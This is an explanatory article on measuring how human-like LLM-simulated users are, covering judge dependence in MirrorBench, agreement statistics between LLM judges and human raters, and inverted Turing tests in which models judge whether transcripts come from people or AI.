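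On QULAC, every simulator, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the judge rated highest, had a less varied vocabulary than real users. On ClariQ, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 had a more varied vocabulary than real users. The judge's top-rated simulators were therefore unrealistic in a way that simple counting could detect. Measures of vocabulary variety, especially Yule's K, are noisy when users type only a few words, so a small difference from real users is weak evidence that a simulator is unrealistic.

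The small specialized simulator, USP, beat several much larger models on GTEval and the rubric in all four collections, and on the win rate in two of them.

### Changing only the judge

To find out how much the scores depend on the judge, Hathidara and colleagues kept GPT-4o as both simulator and assistant on ChatbotArena and replaced only the judge. They tried GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others:

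| Form | Result across judges |
|---|---|
| GTEval | From about 0.45 to 0.81, highest with GPT-4o as judge |
| Win rate minus 0.5 | Clearly positive with GPT-4o and GPT-5; near zero or negative with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Rubric | About 0.96–0.98 with GPT-4o and GPT-5; about 0.79–0.82 with the others |

The most serious result is that the sign changes depending on the judge, so the same simulator can seem either more human than real users or no more human than they are. This may be because OpenAI's models favor text from their own family, but they might also just interpret the instructions differently.

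The rubric looks the most stable of the three partly because its scores are close to the maximum. A score of 0.98 means the judge rejected about 2% of the simulated users, and 0.79 means it rejected about 21%, roughly ten times as many, which is a big difference for a developer who wants to find the unrealistic users.

The simulators' ranking was more stable than their scores. When the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with GPT-4o as the judge, the order stayed broadly the same, but the scores rose and the gaps between simulators shrank. Changing the assistant also left the order mostly intact. This supports using such scores to compare simulators under one fixed judge, but not to report what share of simulated users are human-like.

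Repeating the benchmark does not reveal the problem. Over three to five runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.016 in all 12 combinations of simulator and collection, and the ranking was stable in 11. The difference between judges on GTEval was much larger, at 0.36. The variation between runs is small partly because the researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time.

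Human ratings give some support to one of the judges, Claude 4 Sonnet. Experts rated 50 to 100 conversations for each of several combinations of simulator and collection, without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between their ratings and those scores, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.61–0.70 for GTEval and 0.53–0.67 for the pairwise form. The judge's scores therefore track something that people also perceive. But adding 0.3 to every score would leave the rank correlation unchanged, so these figures don't show whether 0.45 or 0.81 is the right level.

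### Four ways to get 50%

Hathidara and colleagues interpret a win rate of about 50% as a sign that the simulated users are effectively indistinguishable from real ones. But there are other ways to get the same figure. Suppose four judges each compare 100 pairs of real and simulated patients, and see every pair twice, once in each order:

| Judge | Win rate when the simulated patient is first | Win rate when the simulated patient is second | Pairs where it picks the same patient both times | Overall win rate |
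|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | About 50% | About 50% | About 50 | About 50% |
| Always picks the second transcript | 0% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always declares a tie | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always picks the simulated patient for drug questions and the real one for emergencies, with 50 pairs of each | 50% | 50% | 100 | 50% |

Only the first and third results fit a good judge and a perfect simulator, and a judge that ignored the text would also produce them. The second judge has an extreme position bias. Balancing the order keeps this bias from favoring either side, but the judge's verdicts still aren't evidence. The fourth judge can distinguish real from simulated patients every time, but the average hides this.

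A team should record the order of the transcripts and each individual verdict, because together they distinguish these cases. It should also show the judge each pair once in each order. MirrorBench picks the order at random for each of its three repeats, so about a quarter of the pairs appear in the same order all three times.

### Comparing a transcript with itself

MirrorBench includes two optional controls to help interpret the scores. In the *human-human control*, the judge compares a real conversation with an exact copy of itself. In the *proxy-proxy control*, it does the same with a simulated conversation ("proxy" is the benchmark's word for a simulator).

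For GTEval, both controls should score close to 1, because a conversation is perfectly similar to itself. A much lower score would show that the judge is malfunctioning, but a score of 1 would show only that it can recognize a copy.

For the pairwise form, both controls should have a win rate close to 0.5, because there is no difference to find. Even the judge that always picks the second transcript would pass, as long as the order is random. Yet the researchers use these two controls as the ends of a new scale:

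rescaled score = (W − PP) / max(ε, HH − PP), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here W is the simulator's win rate, HH and PP are the average win rates in the human-human and proxy-proxy controls, and ε is 0.000001. A rescaled score of 0 is supposed to mean that the simulator does no better than its own baseline, and a score of 1 is supposed to mean that the judge can't distinguish the simulator from a person.

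If HH and PP are both 0.50, then HH − PP is 0 and the formula divides by ε, which is 0.000001. A win rate of 0.49 then gives −0.01 / 0.000001 = −10,000, which the limit raises to 0. A win rate of 0.51 gives +10,000, which the limit lowers to 1. A win rate of exactly 0.50, which is supposed to mean "indistinguishable", gives 0.

Small chance differences between the controls change the result again:

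| HH | PP | Rescaled score if W = 0.49 | If W = 0.50 | If W = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Differences of this size are expected. With 200 conversations and three verdicts on each, a judge that always picks the second transcript would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points in each control. The rescaled score would then mostly reflect chance.

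The small constant ε prevents division by zero but not this jump, and Hathidara and colleagues describe no other safeguard. Their main comparison of simulators uses the win rate minus 0.5, so the problem doesn't undermine it. A team that reuses the benchmark should also use that measure and leave out the rescaled score.

Self-comparisons are still useful for detecting position bias. The two transcripts are identical, so the correct verdict is always a tie. If the judge answers "B" in 90% of cases, it has a strong bias, which is visible in the counts of "A" and "B" answers but not in the win rate.

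### Comparing two different people

A better control uses transcripts from two people with the same kind of problem. The developer of the health chatbot has 300 pilot conversations with real patients, and could give the judge pairs of conversations in which different patients asked about the same type of complaint.

For GTEval, this shows how similar real people are to one another. Suppose pairs of real patients score 0.60 on average, and simulated patients score 0.55 against comparable real ones. The simulated patients are then nearly as similar to real patients as real patients are to one another, even though 0.55 looks poor next to a self-comparison score of 1. For a fair comparison, the developer also has to pair each simulated patient with a real patient other than the one whose conversation supplied its brief.

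In the pairwise form, pairs of different real people will still average 50% if the developer randomly chooses which person counts as "simulated", so replacing the human-human control with these pairs wouldn't repair the rescaling formula. The pairs do show how strongly the judge prefers some real people to others. If it picks the same patient in both orders in 80% of the pairs, it has firm preferences among real patients, perhaps for those who write short messages. A preference for real over simulated patients might then have the same cause.

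If the developer wants a rescaled win rate anyway, the zero point should come from a deliberately bad simulator, such as one that gets no information about the patient's goal. Suppose that simulator wins 5% of the time. Setting 5% to 0 and 50% to 1 turns a win rate of 32% into (0.32 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.6. If scores aren't capped at 1, a simulator with a win rate of 65% would score 1.33, showing the developer that the judge rates it as more human than real people.

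A simpler control works for the rubric, which is to have the judge score the real transcripts under the same instructions. Hathidara and colleagues offer this as an option and treat the resulting score as an upper bound. The score is a useful reference point, but a judge biased toward simulated users can rate them higher than the real ones.

### What to record

Another team can only interpret or repeat a human-likeness score if it knows how the judge produced it. The minimum record is:

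- *Model version.* "Claude" or even "Claude 4 Sonnet" is too vague. The benchmark used claude-sonnet-4-20250514, and a provider may later change what the shorter name refers to. The simulator and the assistant need the same precision.
- *Prompt.* This means the full text, including the rubric and any instruction about length or unsafe content.
- *Order.* For each pair, keep which transcript came first and which letter the judge returned.
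- *Repeats.* Include the temperature and whether the software reuses stored answers. MirrorBench can store a judge's answers to save money, so a repeat with an identical prompt may just return the first answer again. The paper gives 30 days as the default storage time, while the software documentation by Hathidara and colleagues gives 24 hours.
- *Ties and refusals.* If a simulator has 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties, its win rate is 60% when ties count as half and 75% when the team drops them. Refusals need a separate count, because a judge that declines to answer hasn't judged the user at all.

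## Measuring agreement with human raters

To check whether a language model's verdicts match those people would give, a team asks people to rate some of the transcripts the model judged and measures how well the two sets of ratings agree. A badly chosen sample or statistic can make a poor judge look as good as a person.

### Collecting the human ratings

Which raters to recruit depends on what "human-like" is taken to mean. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends experts wherever possible, and at least highly trained crowdworkers. That advice suits questions that require knowledge, such as whether a simulated patient misunderstands a drug the way real patients do. It suits perceived human-likeness less well, because the aim there is to measure what ordinary readers think. For the health chatbot, the judge has to decide whether a simulated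 patient's lines could pass for a real patient's, so nurses who read patients' messages every day are a sensible choice.

The raters should get exactly the same transcript, definition and scale as the judge. They should not know which transcripts are simulated, how many are, or how the judge and the other raters scored them.

Training raters to judge perceived human-likeness is difficult because there is no correct answer to test them against. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) required its expert raters to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot before the real work began. Their accuracy could be measured because they were comparing a system's answer with a reference answer. If a team studying human-likeness dismisses every rater who disagrees with the researchers, the resulting agreement is only a product of that selection.

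A study can also inflate agreement by accident. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, recruited 151 paid raters through Prolific. One in seven of the items they rated was a quality check, with the correct answer set by the consensus of the LLM judges. Contreras tracked how raters did on these checks but excluded nobody for failing. Excluding them would have kept the raters who tend to agree with the judges, which would have raised the measured agreement between judges and humans.

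How many ratings each transcript needs depends on how much people differ. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × 0.30 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.30)

This gives 0.56 for three raters, 0.68 for five and 0.81 for ten. Three is a practical minimum, because if there are two raters and they disagree, nobody can tell which one is the outlier.

The sample also has to include transcripts that the judge scored low. If the judge rejects 5% of simulated patients, a random sample of 100 will contain about five rejected ones, too few to learn whether people would reject them too. Contreras therefore drew the sample evenly from the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the judges' scores. But Contreras points out that a sample with a wide range of scores produces higher agreement statistics than a typical batch would. A team that samples this way should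 record each transcript's chance of selection, so that it can weight the results to represent the full set.

The health chatbot's developer might take 50 of the 300 pilot conversations and 100 simulated ones, spread over the range of scores, and have five nurses rate all 150. At five minutes each, the 750 ratings would take 62.5 hours. The developer should tune the judge's prompt on other transcripts and use these 150 only for the final comparison, since a prompt will look better than it really is on the sample used to tune it.

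### The same 84%, twice

Suppose one nurse and the judge each mark 100 transcripts as human-like or not, in two different samples:

| | Both say human-like | Only the nurse does | Only the judge does | Neither does | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 82 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Sample B | 42 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 84% | 0.68 |

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

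kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In sample A, the nurse and the judge each call 90 transcripts human-like. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would both say "human-like" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "not human-like" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so Pₑ is 82%. Their actual agreement is only slightly higher, at 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. In sample B, each calls 50 transcripts human-like, so Pₑ is 25% + 25% = 50% and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

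The low kappa in sample A reflects a real problem, because the judge rejected only two of the ten transcripts that the nurse rejected. A judge that called every transcript human-like would agree with the nurse 90% of the time, more often than this judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

But kappa can also fall when the judge hasn't become worse. The judge in sample B agrees with the nurse on 84% of the transcripts she accepts and 84% of those she rejects. If it did as well on a sample with 90 accepted and 10 rejected transcripts, raw agreement would still be 84%, but kappa would drop to 0.43. This makes it risky to compare kappas across samples with different mixes of accepted and rejected transcripts. A team should publish the four cells so that readers can compute whichever statistic they prefer.

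### Which statistic fits which ratings

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes sense for yes-or-no verdicts but not for a scale from 1 to 5. *Weighted kappa* counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The usual weight is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

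*Krippendorff's alpha* is the better choice when there are more than two raters or when not every rater rated every transcript. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same transcript and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. It works for both categories and ordered scales.

The *intraclass correlation* is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between transcripts, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. Its value depends on which form is used. If one rater is always a point stricter than the others, one form counts that as disagreement and another does not. There are also separate forms for a single rating and for the average of several, and the form for averages gives higher values. Contreras, for example, reports 0.18–0.43 for people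 and 0.31–0.82 for LLM judges, but the human figures are for averages and the judges' figures are for single ratings, so the people would look even less consistent in a like-for-like comparison.

*Rank correlation* (usually Spearman's) measures only how closely two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. If a nurse gives four transcripts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though they never agree on a score and Cohen's kappa is −0.23.

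| What the team has | Statistic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, yes or no | Cohen's kappa | Nothing about size, but it shifts with the mix of transcripts |
| Two raters, a scale from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Whether one rater is always stricter or they differ at random |
| Several raters, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Which rater is out of line |
| Several raters, numerical scores | Intraclass correlation | A constant offset, in some forms |
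| Scores used only to rank | Rank correlation | Any error in the level of the scores |

A developer who wants to claim that 60% of simulated patients are human-like needs one of the first four measures, in a form that penalizes a constant offset.

### People as the yardstick

A correlation of 0.6 between a judge's scores and people's, roughly what MirrorBench's judge achieved, is excellent if people correlate with one another at 0.6 but poor if they correlate at 0.9. Judge-human agreement is therefore usually compared with human-human agreement on the same transcripts.

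Many studies compare the judge with the average of the human ratings but compare the humans with one another in pairs. This favors the judge, because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings. If raters correlate with one another at 0.50, the average of five would correlate at about 0.65 with a sixth, similar rater. A judge that also reached 0.65 would seem to beat the humans, although it is only as good as one of them. Studies can correct this by holding out each rater in turn and comparing both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters.

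Matching human-human agreement is also a low standard when people hardly agree with each other. If human ratings on a question correlate at 0.1, the ratings of a judge that is "as good as a human" are mostly noise, so the team has to report the human-human correlation as well as the comparison.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the held-out comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result: may a team use the judge in place of another human rater? It works like this:

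1. At least three people and the judge rate the same transcripts. The authors recommend 50–100, and never fewer than 30.
2. Set one person aside. For each transcript, work out how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the person set aside matches them.
3. Compute the share of transcripts on which the judge matches them at least as well as the person does (ρᶠ), and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does (ρʰ). Ties count toward both.
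4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε. The allowance ε (epsilon) is a head start for the judge, because it is cheaper than a person.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The recommended ε is 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The recommended value is higher for experts because they cost more, so replacing them saves more.

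Suppose five nurses rate 100 transcripts and the team compares the judge with nurse A. The judge matches the other four nurses better than she does on 12 transcripts, worse on 15 and equally well on 73. The judge therefore does at least as well as she does on 85% of transcripts (ρᶠ = 0.85), and she does at least as well as the judge on 88% (ρʰ = 0.88). The test subtracts a margin, ε, from the nurse's score. With ε = 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.68 and does so easily (t = −3.3). With ε = 0.1, it has to beat 0.78, and the result is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.09). The judge did slightly worse than the nurse, and whether it wins depends on ε. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with ε below 0.05. Teams should therefore fix ε before they see the ratings.

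The paper tested six models on ten datasets. Without examples, none of the models passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues had found agreement above 80%. This is partly because statistical power was low, since the set had 120 comparisons with only about two raters on each.

A bad judge can also pass when the human ratings are lopsided. In SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, gave it about as often and passed, while larger models gave it only about 30% of the time and failed. Yet over the whole dataset, Mistral-7B's scores had the lowest correlation with the human scores, at 0.12. This is the same problem as with the judge in sample A that labeled everything "human-like", and the authors suggest giving rare labels more weight. They also warn against recruiting weak raters,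 who are easy to beat, and ask teams to publish how well the human raters agreed with each other so that readers can tell if the raters were weak.

The test has to follow individual raters, which is awkward when each crowdworker rates only a few transcripts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of transcripts with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human raters' alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha must stay above 0.34 after the judge's ratings are swapped in.

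About 100 transcripts are often sufficient. The authors advise against using the test when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2, because the allowance grows as the raters disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. When each judge could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95, although some of that gain may be luck, since the judges got several tries at the same items. On one dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer.

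Whether behavior looks human often has no right answer, and the test handles such cases poorly. If raters fall into groups that understand "human-like" differently, a judge that follows the largest group will usually pass. The authors suggest running the test separately within each group, which works only if the team knows which group each rater belongs to.

### The z-score in Judge's Verdict

Han and colleagues used a different yardstick. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers that three experts had also scored, and first dropped every model whose correlation with the average human score was below 0.80. That left 36. They then computed the kappa between each model and each expert, and between the experts themselves, and asked whether the model stood out from the group:

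z = (κ_model − μ_human) / σ_human

Here κ_model is the model's average kappa with the experts, μ_human is the average kappa between pairs of experts, and σ_human is the standard deviation of those pairwise kappas. A model with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", which here describes how it judges, not whether its text looks human. Twenty-three models qualified. Four more had z above 1, and the authors call them "super-consistent" but leave open whether they judge better or oversimplify hard cases.

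Nine more models would have passed on the correlation step alone. In the paper's example, a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

The z-score makes it easier for a judge to pass when agreement varies more between pairs of experts. With three experts, σ_human is calculated from only three pairs. If the pairs have kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, σ_human is 0.008, and a judge with a kappa of 0.78 fails with z = −2.4. If they have kappas of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the average is still 0.80, but σ_human is 0.08 and the same judge passes with z = −0.2. Even a judge with a kappa of 0.73 would pass. Agreement on human-likeness ratings tends to vary in this way, so the alternative annotator test is safer for them.

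### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in the human ratings pulls their correlation with the judge toward zero, even if the judge is very good. Psychologists have corrected for this since 1904 by dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human ratings)

If the judge and the nurses correlate at 0.50, the nurses' average rating has a reliability of 0.68, and the judge is perfectly repeatable, then the corrected correlation is 0.50 / √0.68 = 0.61. This estimates how the judge would correlate with nurses who made no random errors. It does not correct for errors the nurses share, and it is not the agreement anyone will get in practice, so the uncorrected correlation should be reported with it.

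The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimates are, and those are often uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.53 and a reliability of 0.31 give a corrected correlation of 0.95. If the true reliability were 0.20, the corrected correlation would be 1.19, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

A subtler mistake is to use the wrong kind of reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines statistics that psychologists developed for exams, which teams can compute without human labels. One of them, KR-20, measures whether answers that pass one yes-or-no item on a checklist tend to pass the others. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every point. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223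 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

So a scorer that never makes a mistake also gets 0.52. KR-20 depends mainly on how much the answers differ. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with the same 4.72% error rate scored anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much answer quality varied. Using 0.52 as "the judge's reliability" in the correction formula would raise an observed correlation from 0.60 to 0.83, but the increase would not reflect how well the judge performed.

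The other two statistics concern pass marks, such as accepting a simulated patient who shows at least five of ten signs. The dependability index Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a transcript would get the same result with a different sample of checklist items. For pass marks of four to seven, the judge's decisions were right 90–96% of the time. Φ(λ) was 0.52–0.74 for the judge and only 0.54–0.68 for the error-free verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75–0.85 for the error-free verdicts.

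To fix this, Zhu proposes also computing any such coefficient on the correct labels, where they exist, and reporting how much the transcripts vary. The simplest figures were the most useful. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A team can tell from these error rates that its judge is too lenient, which it could not learn from any reliability coefficient.

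### What studies of simulated behavior found

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins. A model read someone's past posts or messages, or a novel character's lines, and wrote what that person would say next. GPT-5 judged the results by choosing the reply most in character from four candidates and by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real one. Three experts did the same for 50 items per method, without seeing one another's answers.

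| Task | Judge vs. humans | Humans vs. humans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from four (Cohen's kappa) | 0.646 | 0.673 |
| Scoring from 1 to 5 (Spearman) | 0.591 | 0.605 |

The paper concludes that the judge is reliable. The judge is certainly close to a human rater, but 50 items can't show much more than that. With four options chosen about equally often, a kappa of 0.65 between two raters has a standard error of about 0.08, so the judge could be noticeably worse than a person, or better. The task was also to judge how well a reply matched one individual's, with the real reply available, which is easier than deciding whether a stranger's message looks human.

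In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) simulated meetings and debates. Real people interrupt, repeat themselves and dodge questions, and their framework, CoCoEval, assumes that a realistic simulation should do so about as often. Five people and OpenAI's o4-mini rated 54 conversations, some real and some written by GPT-4.1, from 1 to 10. The rank correlation between o4-mini and the people was 0.546 for consistency and 0.586 for collaborativeness, compared with 0.521 and 0.441 among the people. By this measure, o4-mini agreed with the human raters at least as well as they agreed with each other.

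The same raters then marked ten specific behaviors, turn by turn, in 36 conversations with 1,080 turns. Here are four of them, with the correlations computed on the number of cases per conversation:

| Behavior | Humans vs. humans | Judge vs. humans | Turns marked by humans (average) | Turns marked by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 0.728 | 0.673 | 33.4 | 12 |
| Unclear intent | 0.212 | 0.672 | 9.8 | 42 |
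| Repetition | 0.370 | 0.613 | 18.4 | 23 |
| Dodging a question | 0.356 | 0.661 | 16.8 | 38 |

For unclear intent, the judge agreed with people far better than people agreed with one another, but it also found four times as many cases as they did. Both are possible because rank correlation doesn't depend on the overall number of cases found. For interruptions, the judge found about a third as many cases as people did. These differences matter because CoCoEval compares how often the behaviors occur. If the judge overcounts equally in real and simulated conversations, the comparison still roughly works, but a correlation calculated over a mixture of the two can't show whether the overcounting is equal.

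Contreras's study involves no simulated people. It asked 25 chatbots to answer 20 ordinary requests five times each, but it is the clearest illustration of what averaging does. Three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the resulting 2,500 answers on five qualities, and each skipped the models from its own company. The human raters covered 300 of the answers. On those 300, the correlation between people and judges looked like this:

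| Quality | Single answers | Averaged by chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusing) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgment) | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Of the five qualities, agreement was highest for guardedness and lowest for deference. People and judges agree more easily on something they can point to, like a refusal. "Seems human" is probably more like deference than guardedness, which is a reason to ask judges narrower questions.

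Across the 25 chatbots, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words per answer, while people's ratings correlated only 0.44. Contreras takes this as evidence that judges treat verbosity as almost the same thing as length and people don't. That may be right, but the human averages had a reliability of just 0.31. Correcting for this raises the human correlation to about 0.79, so much of the gap could be noise in the human ratings.

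The study also suggests that checking a judge only against other automated measures can be misleading. Each chatbot had filled in a questionnaire about its own behavior. On responsiveness (how well it adapts to the user), these self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, without correcting for the number of qualities). Still, a team that had compared only the two automated measures would have thought both were fine.

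### From ranking simulators to judging one transcript

Averages agree better than single ratings because random errors cancel out. A judge can therefore rank simulators correctly while misjudging a large share of the transcripts.

Suppose readers would accept 70% of simulator A's patients as human and 50% of simulator B's. The judge agrees with the readers 65% of the time, both on patients they accept and on patients they reject. With 1,000 transcripts from each simulator, it will mark about 560 of A's patients as human-like (455 correctly and 105 by mistake) and about 500 of B's. The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the judge will rank A above B more than 99 times in 100, even though its kappa with the readers is below 0.3 for A and 0.3 for B.

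Only random errors cancel out like this. If the judge were biased toward B's style and marked another 10% of B's patients as human-like, B would get the higher score.

A correlation computed on single transcripts can still mislead if the transcripts come from several simulators. If a judge recognized simulator A's style and gave all of A's patients a 4 and all of simulator B's a 2, its scores would correlate with human ratings over the whole set as long as people also rated A's patients higher on average. But the scores wouldn't distinguish between patients from the same simulator. A team that wants to act on individual verdicts has to measure agreement separately within each simulator's transcripts.

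One way to use the judge's individual verdicts is to discard the patients it rejects as unrealistic. In the example, the judge rejects 440 of simulator A's patients, but readers would have accepted 245 of those 440 as human.

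## Testing whether the judge can tell people from simulations

A judge could agree with nurses and still be wrong about whether a transcript came from a real patient, because the nurses could be wrong too. The developer knows which of the health chatbot's conversations came from real patients, so it can check the judge's answers without asking any raters.

Stuart Watt proposed a check of this kind, the *inverted Turing test*, in 1996. In an ordinary Turing test, a person exchanges text messages with someone unseen and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In Watt's version, a machine makes that decision. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) explains that Watt wanted the machine to judge as people do. It passes if it recognizes the same machines that people do and mistakes the same ones for humans, so a judge that identified every author correctly would fail. Later studies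 mostly count correct answers, which is the right score if "human-like" means indistinguishable from real users.

### Reading the conversation afterwards

An LLM judge reads a finished conversation and can't ask questions of its own. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how much that matters in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. They gave 500 transcripts of live Turing tests, half with a human speaker and half with an AI speaker, to 109 students and to GPT-4. They call the students' version a *displaced* Turing test.

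The people who had asked the questions live were right 64.8% of the time, the students 48.6% and GPT-4 36.4%. Both the students and GPT-4 judged the most convincing AI speaker to be human more often than real people (78% against 58% for the students, 71% against 35% for GPT-4). Like MirrorBench's judge on ClariQ, GPT-4 detected a difference between people and machines but was mostly wrong about which was which. It did, however, recognize ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine every time.

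GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts one after another in a single session, although nobody told it which answers were right. With 50 transcripts, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, but 58% is still clearly better than 36%.

The students and the live interrogators came from different populations, and that difference, rather than reading instead of asking questions, may explain the gap between them. The 2025 study drew both groups from the same student pool, and the gap shrank to 64% against 60%, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o, the LLM judge in that study, scored 49%.

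These percentages are hard to interpret because 395 of the 616 conversations (64%) had an AI speaker, so a judge that always answered "AI" would have matched the live interrogators' accuracy. GPT-4o called 81% of the speakers human, and it correctly identified 92% of the people but only 25% of the machines. The average of those two rates is 58.5%, compared with 63% for the students who read the transcripts. By this measure GPT-4o is about 5 points behind the students, instead of 11 by overall accuracy.

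The problem is worse in a study of spoken conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, asked nine AI models whether the speaker in a recording was a person or a machine. The models averaged 45% and people 73%. About two thirds of the 430 test recordings had a machine voice, so always answering "machine" would have scored 67%, more than the best of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 63%. The rates for each kind of recording show what went wrong:

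| Judge | Real people recognized | Voice assistants recognized | Synthesized dialogues recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 70% | 84% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-4o (audio) | 96% | 27% | 1% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 85% | 73% |

GPT-4o called nearly everything human and SeaLLMs-Audio called nearly everything a machine. The researchers also trained a judge for the task, which reached 96%, including 93% on synthesized dialogues, which its training data did not contain. But speech contains a lot of evidence that a transcript lacks. The voice assistants were close to people in coherence and memory, and differed mostly in their flat intonation, missing hesitations and excessive politeness. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about judges of text, but any team that shows its judge one transcript at a time should report its recognition rates for people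 and machines separately.

### Inverse Turing Bench

Showing the judge one human and one AI conversation together removes this problem, because a judge that always gives the same answer scores about 50%. The largest test of LLM judges in this form uses conversations from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In those experiments, an interrogator texted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person.

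Some of the AI speakers had only minimal instructions. Others had the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, usually replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a period. With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of games and Llama 3.1 in 56%. Without it, they passed in 36% and 38%. ELIZA passed in only 23%, which shows that most interrogators were paying attention. In a repeat with longer games of 15 minutes, interrogators still chose GPT-5 with the same persona over the real person 59% of the time.

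Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can seem more human than a human because interrogators compare each speaker with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and the persona fits that idea better than many real people do. They add that the human speakers might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, turned 557 of these pairs into a benchmark. The judge reads both transcripts and says which one has the human speaker. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best LLM judge, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The figures for people come from the original interrogators, who had chosen the questions themselves:

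| Judge | All 557 pairs | AI without persona (286 pairs) | AI with persona (271 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The overall 77.9% averages two very different results and would change with the share of personas in the benchmark. The last column matters most for a simulator, because a simulated patient is also a language model instructed to play someone. Opus did only slightly better than chance there, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 65%.

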